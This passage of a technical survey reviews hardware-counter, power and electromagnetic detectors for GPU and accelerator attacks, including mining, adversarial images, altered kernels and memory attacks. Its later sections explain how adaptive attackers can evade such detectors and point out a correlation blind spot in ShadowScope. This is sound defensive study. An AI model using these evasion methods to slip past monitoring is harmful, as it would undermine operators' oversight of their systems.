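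Foreman distinguishes detectors that use signatures, fixed thresholds or machine learning. A signature can describe a known attack or a permitted program. For example, ConFirm records event counts at chosen points while trusted firmware (the software built into a device) runs, then checks later runs against them. This works well because firmware runs the same code each time and rarely changes. A GPU that serves a single model is similar, so a baseline of permitted work is a sensible starting point.

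Classifiers that learn from examples of attacks need a careful split between training and test data. Zhou and colleagues ran 962 malicious and 962 harmless programs 32 times each. They first split the recordings at random, so a classifier could be trained and tested on different runs of the same program. They then kept all runs of each program together, so every program in the test was new to the classifier. The next table gives F1 scores for three of their six classifiers, from a single split and averaged over 1,000 rounds of testing.

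| Classifier | Single split by recording | Single split by program | Average, by recording | Average, by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.8% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| Decision tree | 83.4% | 80.2% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Neural network | 78.8% | 35.7% | 74.0% | 73.7% |

The neural network's average results barely differ between new and familiar programs, although new programs seem much harder in the single splits. The results varied more from round to round when the programs were new. In this experiment, relying on a single split was therefore more misleading than letting the same program appear in both sets. The split by program may also have been fairly easy, because the malware came from only 35 families and the training data probably included close relatives of the test programs. Leaving entire families out of the training data would be a stricter test.

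Rahman and Tajdari avoided the equivalent mistake on GPUs by keeping each run's windows together. An operator should do the same, test on models and GPUs left out of the training data, and report the range of results as well as the average.

In a follow-up, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale*, write that many researchers avoided these problems after reading the 2018 paper.

### Setting the threshold

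A lower threshold catches more attacks and causes more false alarms. How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 2% false alarm rate, and an operator checks a million runs, of which 100 contain an attack:

- real alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- false alarms: 999,900 × 0.02 = 19,998
- share of alarms that are real: 95 / (95 + 19,998) = 0.47%

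An investigator would go through about 211 of these alarms for each real attack. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500 normal runs.

Das and colleagues saw this effect when they tested a detector for return-oriented programming, which raised 79 correct alarms and 2,019 false ones. In a related test with the same setup, the detector wrongly flagged only 0.007% of harmless readings. Even that rate causes many false alarms when a processor produces millions of readings.

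Studies often hide this problem by testing on equal numbers of attacks and normal runs. Zhou and colleagues report that 15% of their best classifier's alarms were false, and conclude that it would flag 198 of the 1,323 program files in a standard Windows 7 installation. That estimate should use the share of harmless programs that cause an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. The two are close here because half of the test programs were malicious. The random forest's results on new programs imply that it flagged about 14.5% of the harmless ones, which would be 192 of the Windows files, and all of those alarms would be false on a computer with no malware.

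Showing that a false alarm rate is low also takes many normal runs. If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* independent normal runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 normal runs without a false alarm, the rate could therefore still be 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million runs. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 normal runs without a false alarm.

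### Waiting for repeated alarms

An operator can reduce false alarms by acting only when several sampling windows look abnormal. The following table shows the effect of this rule on the same million runs, assuming that each run has exactly as many windows as the rule requires, that an attack lasts through all of them, and that the detector's errors in different windows are independent.

| Rule | Attacks detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Windows needed |
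|---|---|---|---|---|
| One abnormal window | 95 | 19,998 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Two in a row | 90 | 400 | 18% | 2 |
| Two out of three | 99 | 1,184 | 8% | 2 or 3 |
| Three in a row | 86 | 8 | 91% | 3 |

A detector that alerts only after three flagged one-second windows in a row takes three seconds to alert instead of one. The delay hardly matters for cryptocurrency mining, but the detector would never alert on an attack that lasts half a second.

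Longer jobs also give the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. An hour-long job has 3,600 one-second windows, so nearly 3% of normal jobs of that length would still have three false alarms in a row at some point. The operator should therefore measure false alarms per job or per day as well as per window.

Some legitimate jobs are unusual enough to look abnormal in every window, which violates the assumption that errors are independent. If 0.5% of normal jobs are like this, they cause about 5,000 false alarms whichever rule the operator chooses. Fewer than 2% of alarms would then be real under the rule that requires three abnormal windows. These jobs are easy to find because the same ones trigger alarms every time. The operator can add them to the baseline after checking that they are harmless.

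*Fight Hardware with Hardware* (Carnà, Ferracci and colleagues, 2022) builds a more flexible version of this idea into Linux to detect cache attacks, which infer secrets from how long a processor takes to fetch data. The system gives each process a score and adjusts how long it observes the process before treating it as suspect. Because the detector will make mistakes, the system can limit which processor resources a suspected process uses, or turn on security patches for that process alone, rather than stopping it. Some of these patches can slow programs by up to 30%, but a false alarm doesn't destroy anyone's work. A GPU operator could respond in a similarly mild way, for example by collecting more detailed readings from a suspected job before stopping it.

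### Testing speed, overhead and new attacks

Accuracy is only part of what a test should measure. Kosasih, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed detectors for cache attacks and concluded that they weren't ready for real use. They identified four shortcomings, in accuracy, overhead, detection speed and the attacks that researchers had considered. Kosasih (2023), in *A Tale of Unrealized Hope*, an earlier version of the review, gives figures for 48 papers:

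- **Accuracy:** nine papers didn't measure it, and most of the others reported some false alarms.
- **Overhead:** 17 papers didn't measure it. Of the 31 that did, only three measured it fairly, with the detector and the test program sharing a processor core.
- **Detection speed:** 16 papers measured how long detection took or how much of the attack had already happened. Another 15 gave only the interval between readings.
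- **Attacks considered:** attackers can change their methods to avoid a detector, but only eight papers tested any modified attack.

Kosasih also had trouble repeating the published results. Two of the detectors were available online, and 13 other research teams sent their code, but only two detectors in total worked. One missed 13.9% of attacks and raised no false alarms. The other missed 15.7% and flagged half of the harmless programs.

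To study the effect of the reading interval, Kosasih built a detector and tested it on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless programs.

| Interval between readings | Attacks missed | False alarm rate | Time to detect an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0% | 0% | Up to 300 ms |
| 10 ms | 43% | 0% | 100 ms |
| 1 ms | 42.3% | 2.8% | Longer than with the 10 ms interval |

More frequent readings made the detector less accurate. Harmless programs and attacks both have moments with very many or very few cache misses, and a short window may contain only such a moment. Das and colleagues found a similar effect when they used interrupts to read the counters. Their detection rate was 19% with an interrupt after every six mispredicted returns and zero with an interrupt after each one, because the interrupts add to the instruction count. An operator should therefore test several intervals and measure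 the time from the start of an attack to the alarm.

Kosasih's detector slowed a file-compression program by 3.4% when the two could run on different cores, and by 51.7% when they had to share one. A GPU monitor could similarly show low overhead in a test on a server with idle processor cores, then slow the service down when all the cores are busy. The operator should measure overhead at full load, including both the program that collects the readings and the one that classifies them.

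The test should include some types of attack that the operator didn't use to build the detector. For the mining example, these could be different mining programs, running at different intensities, on GPUs that are also serving the model. If the detector catches every familiar program but few new ones, it has probably learned details of the familiar ones instead of the general effect of mining.

### Testing again after every change

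A new driver, library, model or replacement GPU can change the normal readings. If alarms begin on every updated machine right after the change, the likely cause is an outdated baseline, though a malicious update could look the same. It is safer to update a few GPUs first, record a new baseline on them and repeat the tests before updating the rest. The tests are necessary even if the detector raises no alarms, because an update can also make an attack look more like the old baseline.

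Kotha (2026) studied this problem in *Securing Processors from Hardware Exploits*, using detectors for Spectre on Intel, AMD and ARM processors. Detectors that worked on one machine failed on different hardware or when other programs were running. Kotha's detector adjusts itself using new readings that nobody has labelled as normal or malicious. This restored its ability to detect most attacks and took about 85% less computing time than full retraining. But a detector that adjusts itself automatically could learn to accept an attack that is present in the new readings.

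The detector can also develop faults. Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues (*Silent Blindness*, 2026) studied malware detectors built directly into a chip's circuits. They simulated 453,174 faults and ran the damaged detectors on 7,400 recorded examples. Each fault either fixed one of the detector's internal decisions at a single answer or flipped a bit in a stored number. They called a fault critical if it lowered the detection rate by at least 5 percentage points, and silent if it changed both the detection rate and the false alarm rate by less than 0.1 points.

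In detectors based on decision trees, an average of 5.7% of faults were critical and 70.2% were silent. In detectors that multiply readings by stored weights and add the results, 14.3% were critical and 30.9% were silent. A tree has many decisions that each affect few programs, whereas a weighted sum may depend on a few numbers. Most silent faults are harmless on average, but they can hide a change for one type of malware. The worst single critical fault in one decision tree cut its detection rate from 97.0% to 36.9%, and a single flipped bit in one weighted-sum detector cut that detector's rate to zero.

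Using fewer counters can make a detector more fragile. For one type of weighted-sum detector, going from 16 counters to two raised the share of critical faults from 18.8% to 46.7%. Combining ten separately trained detectors by an equal-weight vote lowered the share in 26 of 27 comparisons, but it takes about ten times as much circuitry. Protecting only the most important parts of a detector needs less. For the decision tree with the 60-point loss, the researchers predict that protecting 16 of its 115 parts would limit the worst loss to 3.3 points if the protection works perfectly. They simulated all of these faults in models of the detectors, not in physical chips. A GPU operator's detector would more likely run as software on a server, where memory error correction would repair many single-bit faults.

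An operator may not notice even a severe fault from the number of alarms. In the example with a million runs, a fall in the detection rate from 95% to 35% would reduce the total from 20,093 alarms to 20,033. The operator therefore has to replay known attacks regularly and count how many the detector catches. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues give a formula for the approximate number of labelled examples needed to notice a change of size *d* in a rate *p*:

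n ≈ 7.8 × p × (1 − p) / d²

By this formula, it takes about 150 attacks to detect a 5-point change from a 95% detection rate. A drop as large as the decision tree's would show up after about ten attacks, because a detector that was working normally would catch nearly all of them and the degraded one would catch only about four.

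## Checking for adversarial inputs

An adversarial photograph normally takes as many operations to process as the original, so a detector based on hardware readings has to rely on the smaller effects that data can have on caches, power and timing. Researchers who build such detectors hypothesize that an altered image activates different neurons (the units that make up a layer), which changes what the hardware does. *EMShepherd* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a picture of a sandal altered so that a model labels it as trousers. From layer to layer, the model's responses move away from the usual pattern for sandals without coming to resemble the pattern for trousers. A monitor with access to the model's answer can therefore check whether the hardware behaved as it usually does for that answer.

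### Counts on ordinary processors

Alam and Mukhopadhyay tested whether a processor's event counts depend on what is in the picture it is classifying. They ran two image classifiers on an Intel Xeon processor, one for MNIST's handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. They used perf to record events for four of the ten classes in each collection, then compared every pair of classes within each collection with a t-test, which measures how far apart two averages are relative to the variation in the data. Average cache misses differed significantly in all 12 pairs, while branch counts differed significantly in only three. If the 12 comparisons were independent, three or more significant differences would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so branch counts probably vary slightly with the class too.

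A monitor may be unable to classify a single image even when the averages for two classes clearly differ. MNIST has about 1,000 test images of each digit. With that many images, the t-value of 21.8 for one pair of digits means that their average cache misses are about one standard deviation apart. If the counts follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor that used one image's cache misses to choose between the two digits would be right about 69% of the time. It would be right 82% of the time for the most different pair and 52% for the most similar pair, which is barely better than chance. Alam and Mukhopadhyay also seem to have recorded one class at a time, so changes in background activity could explain part of the difference. They didn't test any adversarial images.

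Alam and Michail Maniatakos later built a detector on the same idea, *AdvHunter* (2024). It needs only the model's final answer and the processor's counts, so a customer could use it on a model whose internals the vendor keeps secret. It uses Gaussian mixtures, which combine several bell curves and so suit counts that cluster around more than one typical value. It treats an image as suspect if its counts would be very unlikely under the mixture for normal images. Bouhlal and Brust, in *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, give its best accuracy as 99.25%, using cache misses. A comparison in *AdvScan* gives 98.74%.

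Bouhlal and Brust also describe a 2020 study by Derasari, Koppineedi and Venkataramani that found the opposite. The researchers altered images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the model's error. Some processor counts changed by about 1%, but not consistently, and they found no pattern that separated altered images from normal ones. The attack was weak, which may explain part of the disagreement. Differences in software may explain more, because the values being processed affect the counts only where a program branches on them, skips zeros or uses them to look up addresses.

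### Status values from a GPU

In *Detect Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks With GPU Monitoring*, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2021) ran the most direct test of ordinary GPU readings. They used nvidia-smi to sample a Quadro RTX 5000, a workstation GPU, about every 30 milliseconds. They kept 12 of the roughly 100 available indicators, leaving out timestamps and anything that stayed constant, including memory in use. An earlier study had seen memory use jump during attacks, possibly because defensive software was running at the same time.

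The researchers trained four models on each of three image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which has larger colour photographs. They then altered the test images with 14 attacks. Eight of the attacks use the model's weights to work out the alteration, and six use only its outputs. The researchers also tested completely black and completely white images as extreme cases.

Temperature could have ruined the experiment. The GPU started at about 30°C and rose above 60°C as it worked. If the researchers had run all the normal images first, a detector could have recognised the adversarial ones just from the heat. They therefore alternated:

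1. The model classified normal images for 15 seconds while the monitor recorded the GPU.
2. The researchers discarded the first and last 50 readings, in case the GPU behaved differently while starting or stopping, and paused for two seconds.
3. The model classified images from one attack for 15 seconds in the same way.
4. It went back to normal images, then on to the next attack, until it had been through all of them.
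5. The whole sequence ran 25 to 30 times, with the images in a new order each time.

The recordings took more than 150 hours and gave about 800,000 readings per model, half of them from normal images. A neural network then learned to classify single readings by whether the GPU was processing normal or adversarial images, a task on which guessing would be right half the time.

With all the attacks pooled, accuracy on MNIST was above 70% for every model and reached 81% for one. It was clearly lower on the other two datasets, and the better CIFAR-10 results were 65% and 67%. If errors at 67% accuracy are equally common on normal and adversarial readings, a third of normal readings cause a false alarm, or about 11 per second.

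The detector was more accurate when it had to recognise only one attack. On MNIST, accuracy was above 80% in most cases and above 90% for four of the attacks. On three of the CIFAR-10 models, accuracy was also above 90% for one attack. Across all the tests, accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90%. An operator wouldn't know in advance which attack to expect, so the results from pooled attacks are closer to real use.

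Detection accuracy was nearly the same whether the researchers used all the altered images or only those that had fooled the model. The readings apparently reflect the change to the image rather than the model's mistake, so a photograph with harmless noise might also cause an alarm.

Power draw was the most informative of the 12 indicators, which fits the experiments showing that power varies with the data a GPU multiplies. But even power draw carried little information about whether an image was adversarial.

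The results may be inflated because Zoppi and Ceccarelli shuffled the readings before splitting them into training and test sets, so readings from the same 15-second block could end up in both. Alternating the blocks prevents temperature from being higher for attacks overall, but each block still has its own combination of temperature, clock speed and power, which a flexible detector could memorise.

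The long blocks also make detection easier than it would be on most services. If a GPU classifies 10,000 small images per second, each 30-millisecond reading covers 300 images. In the experiment, either all 300 were adversarial or none were. If an attacker slips one altered image in among 299 normal ones, the effect on average power is 300 times smaller. Zoppi and Ceccarelli say their method couldn't detect a few adversarial images scattered among normal ones, but they point out that some attacks last, for example when a car's camera films a sticker on a traffic sign in many successive frames. Larger images also make detection easier, because a GPU may process only 10 to 30 of them per second, so a reading covers about one image.

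### A test with one image at a time

Bouhlal and Brust, of the German Aerospace Center, tried using system readings to check individual images. They used a Jetson AGX Orin, a small NVIDIA computer for drones and robots, to run a model that finds ships in satellite photographs. They started NVIDIA's monitoring tool just before the model processed each image and stopped it just afterwards. The tool recorded memory use, processor and GPU load, temperatures and power every 10 milliseconds.

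The researchers processed each original photograph in turn with its altered versions, so that warming and memory use affected all of them equally. There were ten kinds of alteration, with 10,000 images of each. Two were adversarial attacks, FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats FGSM's step several times. The other eight were ordinary distortions such as blur, random noise and inverted colours.

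| Readings | Accuracy across the ten alterations |
|---|---|
| System readings (load, temperature, power, memory) | 48–51% |
| Model's output and running times | 51–84% |
| Properties of the image, such as texture and fine detail | 99–100% |

The system readings were no better than guessing. The running times also helped little, and the better results in the second row came mainly from statistics of the model's output. Bouhlal and Brust suggest that background programs hide any small effect of the image because the monitoring tool covers the entire computer.

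Their result suggests that Zoppi and Ceccarelli's accuracy depended on long runs of adversarial images, the shuffled readings, or both. It doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because the device, the model and most of the alterations were different. Simple checks of the image worked almost perfectly, although the classifier had seen examples of each alteration in training. An operator who can see the images would do better to start with these checks.

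### Power and electromagnetic signals

nvidia-smi gives about 33 readings per second. Laboratory equipment can take billions, enough to follow changes within a single layer. Three groups have built detectors that measure a chip's power or electromagnetic signals this way. They use small chips, and they need physical access or an added sensor.

Ding and colleagues held an electromagnetic probe near a ready-made accelerator design from the chip maker Xilinx. It ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. The accelerator classified pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a collection with ten classes of clothing. The detector works as follows:

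1. It divides the recording into segments, most of which correspond to part of a layer.
2. It keeps the frequencies around 150 MHz, the speed at which the accelerator runs, and discards the rest as noise.
3. For each segment, a small neural network estimates which kind of clothing is in the picture. These estimates were right 70% of the time at best, and for some segments no more often than guessing.
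4. The detector puts the scores from the useful segments together and compares them with the usual scores for the class that the main model reported. If they don't fit, it raises an alarm.

The detector learns from normal images only. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of normal images, it caught an average of 91% of images altered with PGD and 94% of those altered with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest alteration that fools the model. It caught nearly all altered images for most classes, but only 66% to 75% when an attack made the model answer "T-shirt" or "shirt", because normal pictures of similar clothes produce similar signals. An alarm came 169 milliseconds after the model finished.

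The measurements have to be very fast. When the researchers lowered the sampling rate from two billion to one billion readings per second, accuracy for the first segment dropped from 65% to 32%. They also found less information in a layer that did much of its work in parallel. This is discouraging for data-center GPUs, which do thousands of operations at once.

In *A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2023) put the sensor on the chip itself. Their detector, UniGuard, protects an FPGA version of an open accelerator design from NVIDIA. The sensor sends a signal down a chain of small circuits. When the accelerator draws more power, the voltage drops and the circuits slow down, so the signal doesn't get as far before the next reading. The sensor takes up less than 0.5% of the FPGA's logic.

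UniGuard learns from examples of attacks as well as normal runs. It classifies each run as normal, adversarial, backdoor or model theft. Yan and colleagues trained and tested it on 400 randomly generated digit classifiers, and report overall accuracy of 94.0%. That figure treats adversarial inputs and model theft as one group, because some methods of model theft send adversarial images. With the two groups separated, UniGuard identified only 68.6% of adversarial inputs correctly, and overall accuracy was 87.9%. It recognised 97.4% of normal runs, so about one in 38 caused a false alarm.

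The detector performed worse under new conditions. It identified 62.6% of adversarial and model-theft inputs when the attack methods were not in its training data. When the researchers moved the sensor to another part of the chip, overall accuracy fell to between 41% and 48%. Adding some recordings from the new positions to the training data raised accuracy to between 70% and 91%.

*AdvScan* has the best results and uses the simplest hardware. It runs on two microcontrollers, the kind of chip that controls household appliances, and measures their power through a resistor in the supply line. For each class, the defender records the power used to process about 100 normal images, picks one recording as the reference trace, and calculates how closely the others match it. At run time, the detector compares each new recording with the reference trace for the class the model predicted. It raises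 an alarm if a match that poor would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

The detector checks only the last layer, where the effect of an altered image was strongest. In one example, where the last layer had a separate neuron for each digit, an image of a zero that the model misclassified as a six produced an unusually low value at the neuron for zero and a high one at the neuron for six. In 318,400 tests with images and spoken words, *AdvScan* missed 40 adversarial inputs and raised no false alarms.

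The microcontroller can also run the detector, which raises the total time per image from about 1 millisecond to 2.6 milliseconds. But its built-in converter takes only about five million readings per second, too few to record the 26 MHz signal directly. *AdvScan* gives no separate accuracy for this arrangement, so its reported results may not apply here. The defender also has to update the reference traces as the chip ages.

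| Detector | What it reads | Chip | Learns from | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoppi and Ceccarelli | 12 status values every 30 ms | Workstation GPU | Normal and adversarial images | Below 60% to above 90% accuracy |
| Bouhlal and Brust (system readings only) | Load, temperature, power and memory every 10 ms | Jetson AGX Orin | Normal and altered images | No better than guessing |
| Ding and colleagues | Electromagnetic signal | FPGA accelerator | Normal images | Detects 91–94%, with 10% false alarms |
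| Yan and colleagues | Voltage on the chip | FPGA accelerator | Normal runs and three kinds of attack | Identifies 68.6% of adversarial inputs, with 2.6% false alarms |
| *AdvScan* | Power through a resistor | Microcontrollers | Normal inputs | Misses 40 in 318,400 tests, with no false alarms |

The detectors with the best results measure one small chip that processes one image at a time. These results don't show that the same methods would work on a data-center GPU that processes large batches.

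### Attackers who know about the detector

Most of these tests used standard attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. A real attacker may know about the detector and look for images that fool both it and the model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten software detectors and found ways around all of them. It showed that adversarial images need not have the features that had seemed to distinguish them from normal images.

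Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explains why a reliable detector is so difficult to build. In his proof, a detector is a model that either labels an image or rejects it. Call the detector robust up to a distance ε if it labels the original image correctly and never gives a wrong label to any altered version within ε. It may reject the altered versions. The distance could be, for example, the largest change to any pixel. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that always gives an answer and is robust up to ε/2:

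1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all the images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

If an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat by at most ε/2, the search in step 2 will find an image the detector accepts, because the original photograph is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most ε/2 from the altered photograph and therefore at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The detector never gives a wrong label within ε of the original, so the answer is "cat".

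The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof is still a useful check on published results, because nobody knows how to make classifiers much more robust just by giving them more computing time. For example, if a detector handles 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, the proof implies a classifier that is right on 90% of images with changes of up to 4/255. The best classifiers at the time were right on about 79%. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Later tests broke many of these detectors completely.

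The proof doesn't depend on how a detector works, so it also covers detectors that measure power. *AdvScan*'s tests included changes of up to 0.1 of the pixel range, or about 25/255. If it caught nearly every harmful image within that distance, the proof would imply that a classifier exists that is almost as accurate on images with changes of up to 13/255 as on normal ones. That would be far better than 79% at 4/255. It is much more likely that some images within AdvScan's tested distance would fool both the model and the detector, and that the standard attacks missed them because they weren't designed to find them.

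Two of the hardware studies tested attackers who try to avoid detection. Yan and colleagues let an attacker adjust an image over up to 65,536 attempts, using UniGuard's responses as a guide. The attacker almost never succeeded, partly because noise in the voltage readings made it hard to tell which adjustments helped. But these adjustments could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, while one of the attacks UniGuard was trained on changed pixels by up to half the range.

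The attacker in the *AdvScan* test starts with a strong alteration and weakens it until the alarm stops. In all 500 runs of each attack, the altered image no longer fooled the model once the alarm stopped. This attacker never searches for a different alteration that would produce a normal power trace. Ding and colleagues argue that controlling a chip's electromagnetic signals in this way would be extremely hard, but they didn't test it.

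In a stronger test, an attacker could buy the same chip, record its signals for many images and train a neural network to predict the detector's response. The attacker could then use that network to search for images that fool the model without triggering the detector. Until a detector has passed such a test, its score mainly measures how well it detects attacks that were not designed to evade it.

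### Language models

Among the methods described so far, the nearest equivalent for language models is the detector by Lv and colleagues, which counts the GPU threads each expert uses. It looks for harmful requests, whether or not they are worded to get past the model's safety training.

Electromagnetic signals can also carry information about the values a language model computes. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, running on an Arm processor. The attacker records the signal from the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. Each recording contains about 11 million readings over about 22.5 milliseconds. The recordings reveal information about the model's internal state and the tokens it writes. A defender could record the same signal, but would still have to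 work out what an adversarial input looks like in it.

The methods for images don't carry over easily to language models. Ding and colleagues' detector and *AdvScan* compare each input with normal examples of the class the model assigned to it, and most of the datasets have only ten classes. Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and a harmful answer uses mostly the same tokens as a harmless one. A detector would have to judge whole sequences of tokens, and on a busy server the signals from many users' requests would overlap. An operator who is allowed to read the prompts can check the text directly, so hardware readings would be most useful where privacy rules or a contract prevent that.

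## Checking for altered kernels and memory attacks

Performance counts are much more likely to reveal an altered or skipped kernel than an adversarial photograph, because the photograph leaves the model's program unchanged. ShadowScope, a system that Almusaddar and colleagues built for NVIDIA GPUs, compares each kernel's counts with a reference trace from a trusted run. The researchers also used it to look for attacks on the GPU's memory.

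### How ShadowScope checks a kernel

The owner of a program has to prepare it for checking, because CUPTI can measure only kernels in its own context. The whole process works as follows:

1. The owner adds the marker kernels described earlier, with their bursts of atomic operations, before and after each kernel that needs checking. Few of the tested programs use these operations for anything else.
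2. The program runs on a trusted system while CUPTI records four events: instructions executed, memory loads, memory stores and atomic operations. On a V100, one reading contains 320 numbers, four for each multiprocessor.
3. The bursts of atomic operations divide the recording into segments, one for each kernel. These segments become the reference traces.
4. ShadowScope later records a live run in the same way and compares each segment with its reference trace. It accepts the segment as a match if the correlation between the two is above 0.8.
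5. Four mismatches in a row raise an alarm. ShadowScope tolerates up to three.

The markers can also carry information such as the input size. A kernel that processes 64 images produces a different trace from one that processes a single image, so ShadowScope needs this information to select the right reference trace.

The correlation measures whether two recordings rise and fall together. For reference values x and new values y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, the standard formula is

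r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Suppose a kernel executed 10, 40, 40 and 10 million instructions in four successive readings of the trusted run. If a live run gives 11, 42, 38 and 9 million, r is 0.99, which is a clear match. ShadowScope also slides one recording along the other to find the best fit, because the two recordings rarely start at the same moment.

A detector that uses the standard formula for this measure would miss extra work that follows the same rhythm as the original kernel. For example, a run with 20, 80, 80 and 20 million instructions would score exactly 1, although it does twice as much work as the original. Comparing the totals as well would catch the extra work.

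ShadowScope also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the program on the host or the counter readings. That is reasonable for an attacker who only exploits a bug in a GPU kernel, but some newer memory attacks give the attacker control of the host too.

### A missing layer in CifarNet

CifarNet is a small image classifier that runs as eight kernels, so the markers in a normal trace separate eight bursts of instructions. Almusaddar and colleagues tried an attack from earlier research that exploits a memory bug to skip a layer or replace its kernel with one that does nothing. The new trace was missing the second kernel and had only seven bursts.

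| Position in the trace | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Kernel 1 | Kernel 2 | Kernel 3 | Kernel 4 | Kernel 5 | Kernel 6 | Kernel 7 | Kernel 8 |
| Attack | Kernel 1 | Kernel 3 | Kernel 4 | Kernel 5 | Kernel 6 | Kernel 7 | Kernel 8 | None |

If ShadowScope compares the segments in order, skipping one layer leaves the wrong kernel in positions 2 to 7. That can cause six mismatches in a row, enough for an alarm in a single run. An altered kernel that stays in its place would cause only one mismatch per run, so an alarm would take at least four runs even if ShadowScope tracked each kernel separately. A server that runs the same model many times a second would complete those runs quickly.

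CUPTI's activity records would probably reveal this attack too, so the counts are more useful when an attacker replaces a kernel with one that runs for about as long.

### Results for four attacks

Almusaddar and colleagues tested four kinds of attack: buffer overflows, skipped layers, memory hammering and a slowdown attack. In a buffer overflow, the attacker supplies more data than a program has reserved space for. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, including addresses that determine which code runs next, so the GPU runs the attacker's code. The slowdown attack exploits a protection in some memory chips, which pause part of their memory when a program accesses it too often. Deliberately triggering these pauses made other programs on the GPU up to 4.8 times slower in earlier research.

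For each program, the researchers recorded 100 reference traces, 100 normal runs and 100 runs under attack. The percentages in the table are averages across the programs.

| Attack | GPU | Programs | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | V100 | 7 small benchmarks | 96% | 9% | sortingNetworks: 87% detected, 25% false alarms |
| Skipped or empty layers | V100 | 4 image classifiers | 95% | 2% | ResNet-50: 89% detected, 4% false alarms |
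| Memory hammering | RTX 4060 | 7 benchmarks | About 100% | 4% | huffman: 12% false alarms |
| Slowdown | RTX 4060 | 7 benchmarks | 100% | 4% | huffman: 12% false alarms |

The false alarms came mostly from programs with short kernels. For some of the fastest kernels, including those in sortingNetworks, CUPTI returned fewer than 20 readings per kernel. One or two odd readings can spoil the match in such a short recording. The researchers found the same problem with huffman, where accuracy fell with fewer than 50 readings per kernel.

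With only 100 normal runs per program, the true false-alarm rate could be about 3% even if none of those runs raised a false alarm. That would be too high for a service that checks every run.

The hammering and slowdown tests used the cache and device-memory events. The normal runs contained only the benchmark, while the attack runs also contained a program that accessed memory heavily. ShadowScope may therefore have detected that a second program was using memory heavily, rather than anything specific to an attack. A fairer test would include normal runs in which the benchmark runs alongside a harmless program that also accesses memory heavily.

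### Other jobs on the same GPU

Almusaddar and colleagues measured how harmless programs running at the same time change a trace, but they didn't report how often these changes would cause an alarm. They recorded AlexNet, another image classifier, 20 times on its own and 20 times in each test with other programs running. They compared the traces using dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes parts of one recording to fit another. A score of 1 means a perfect fit.

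AlexNet scored 0.982 on its own, 0.953 alongside more copies of AlexNet, and 0.897 alongside a simple program that adds lists of numbers. The researchers still consider 0.897 a strong similarity but say it could lead to more false alarms. These scores aren't directly comparable with ShadowScope's threshold of 0.8, which applies to correlation.

The researchers name this interference as one of four limits of NVIDIA's existing monitoring. The others are the low sampling rate, restrictions on which events CUPTI can collect together, and profiling overhead.

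### A version built into the GPU

To get around these limits, Almusaddar and colleagues designed ShadowScope+, which checks kernels on the chip. Each multiprocessor has a monitoring unit with eight 32-bit counters. At the end of a sampling window, the unit stores the counts with a timestamp, resets the counters and sends the stored values to a new circuit called the validator. The validator adds up the counts from all the multiprocessors running the kernel and subtracts the reference values. If a difference exceeds its threshold, the validator signals the GPU to stop the kernel and notifies the host.

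The software version waits for four mismatches, but this design can stop a kernel after a single abnormal window. The threshold therefore matters more, since a false alarm would interrupt someone's work.

Nobody has built the chip. The researchers tested the design in GPGPU-Sim, a program that simulates a GPU cycle by cycle, modeling NVIDIA's GTX 480, a 2010 GPU with 15 multiprocessors and no matrix units. They ran four small benchmarks and two neural networks, AlexNet and CifarNet. The checking slowed these programs by 4.6% on average, ranging from 0.4% for a sorting program to 9.2% for CifarNet. Most of the delay comes from moving counts and reference values over connections that the program also needs, so neural networks, which use memory heavily, slow down more.

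On the GTX 480, the extra circuits would take up 0.03% of the chip's area and add about 0.3% to its dynamic power, the power that circuits use when they switch. A data-center GPU has many more multiprocessors sending counts to the validator, so its overhead could be different.

The simulated security tests covered only buffer overflows and skipped layers. For four benchmarks, the similarity between normal and attacked kernels was below 0.09, and the missing layer was obvious in both neural networks. Almusaddar and colleagues don't give a false alarm rate for this version and didn't test it against memory hammering.

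A validator on the chip could be useful in confidential computing, where NVIDIA turns off the counters for both the customer and the operator. In principle, the chip could check the counts against reference values and report only whether they matched. However, ShadowScope+ keeps its reference values in the GPU's ordinary memory, so it would need a way to protect them from an attacker who can change that memory.

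### Rowhammer reaches GPU memory

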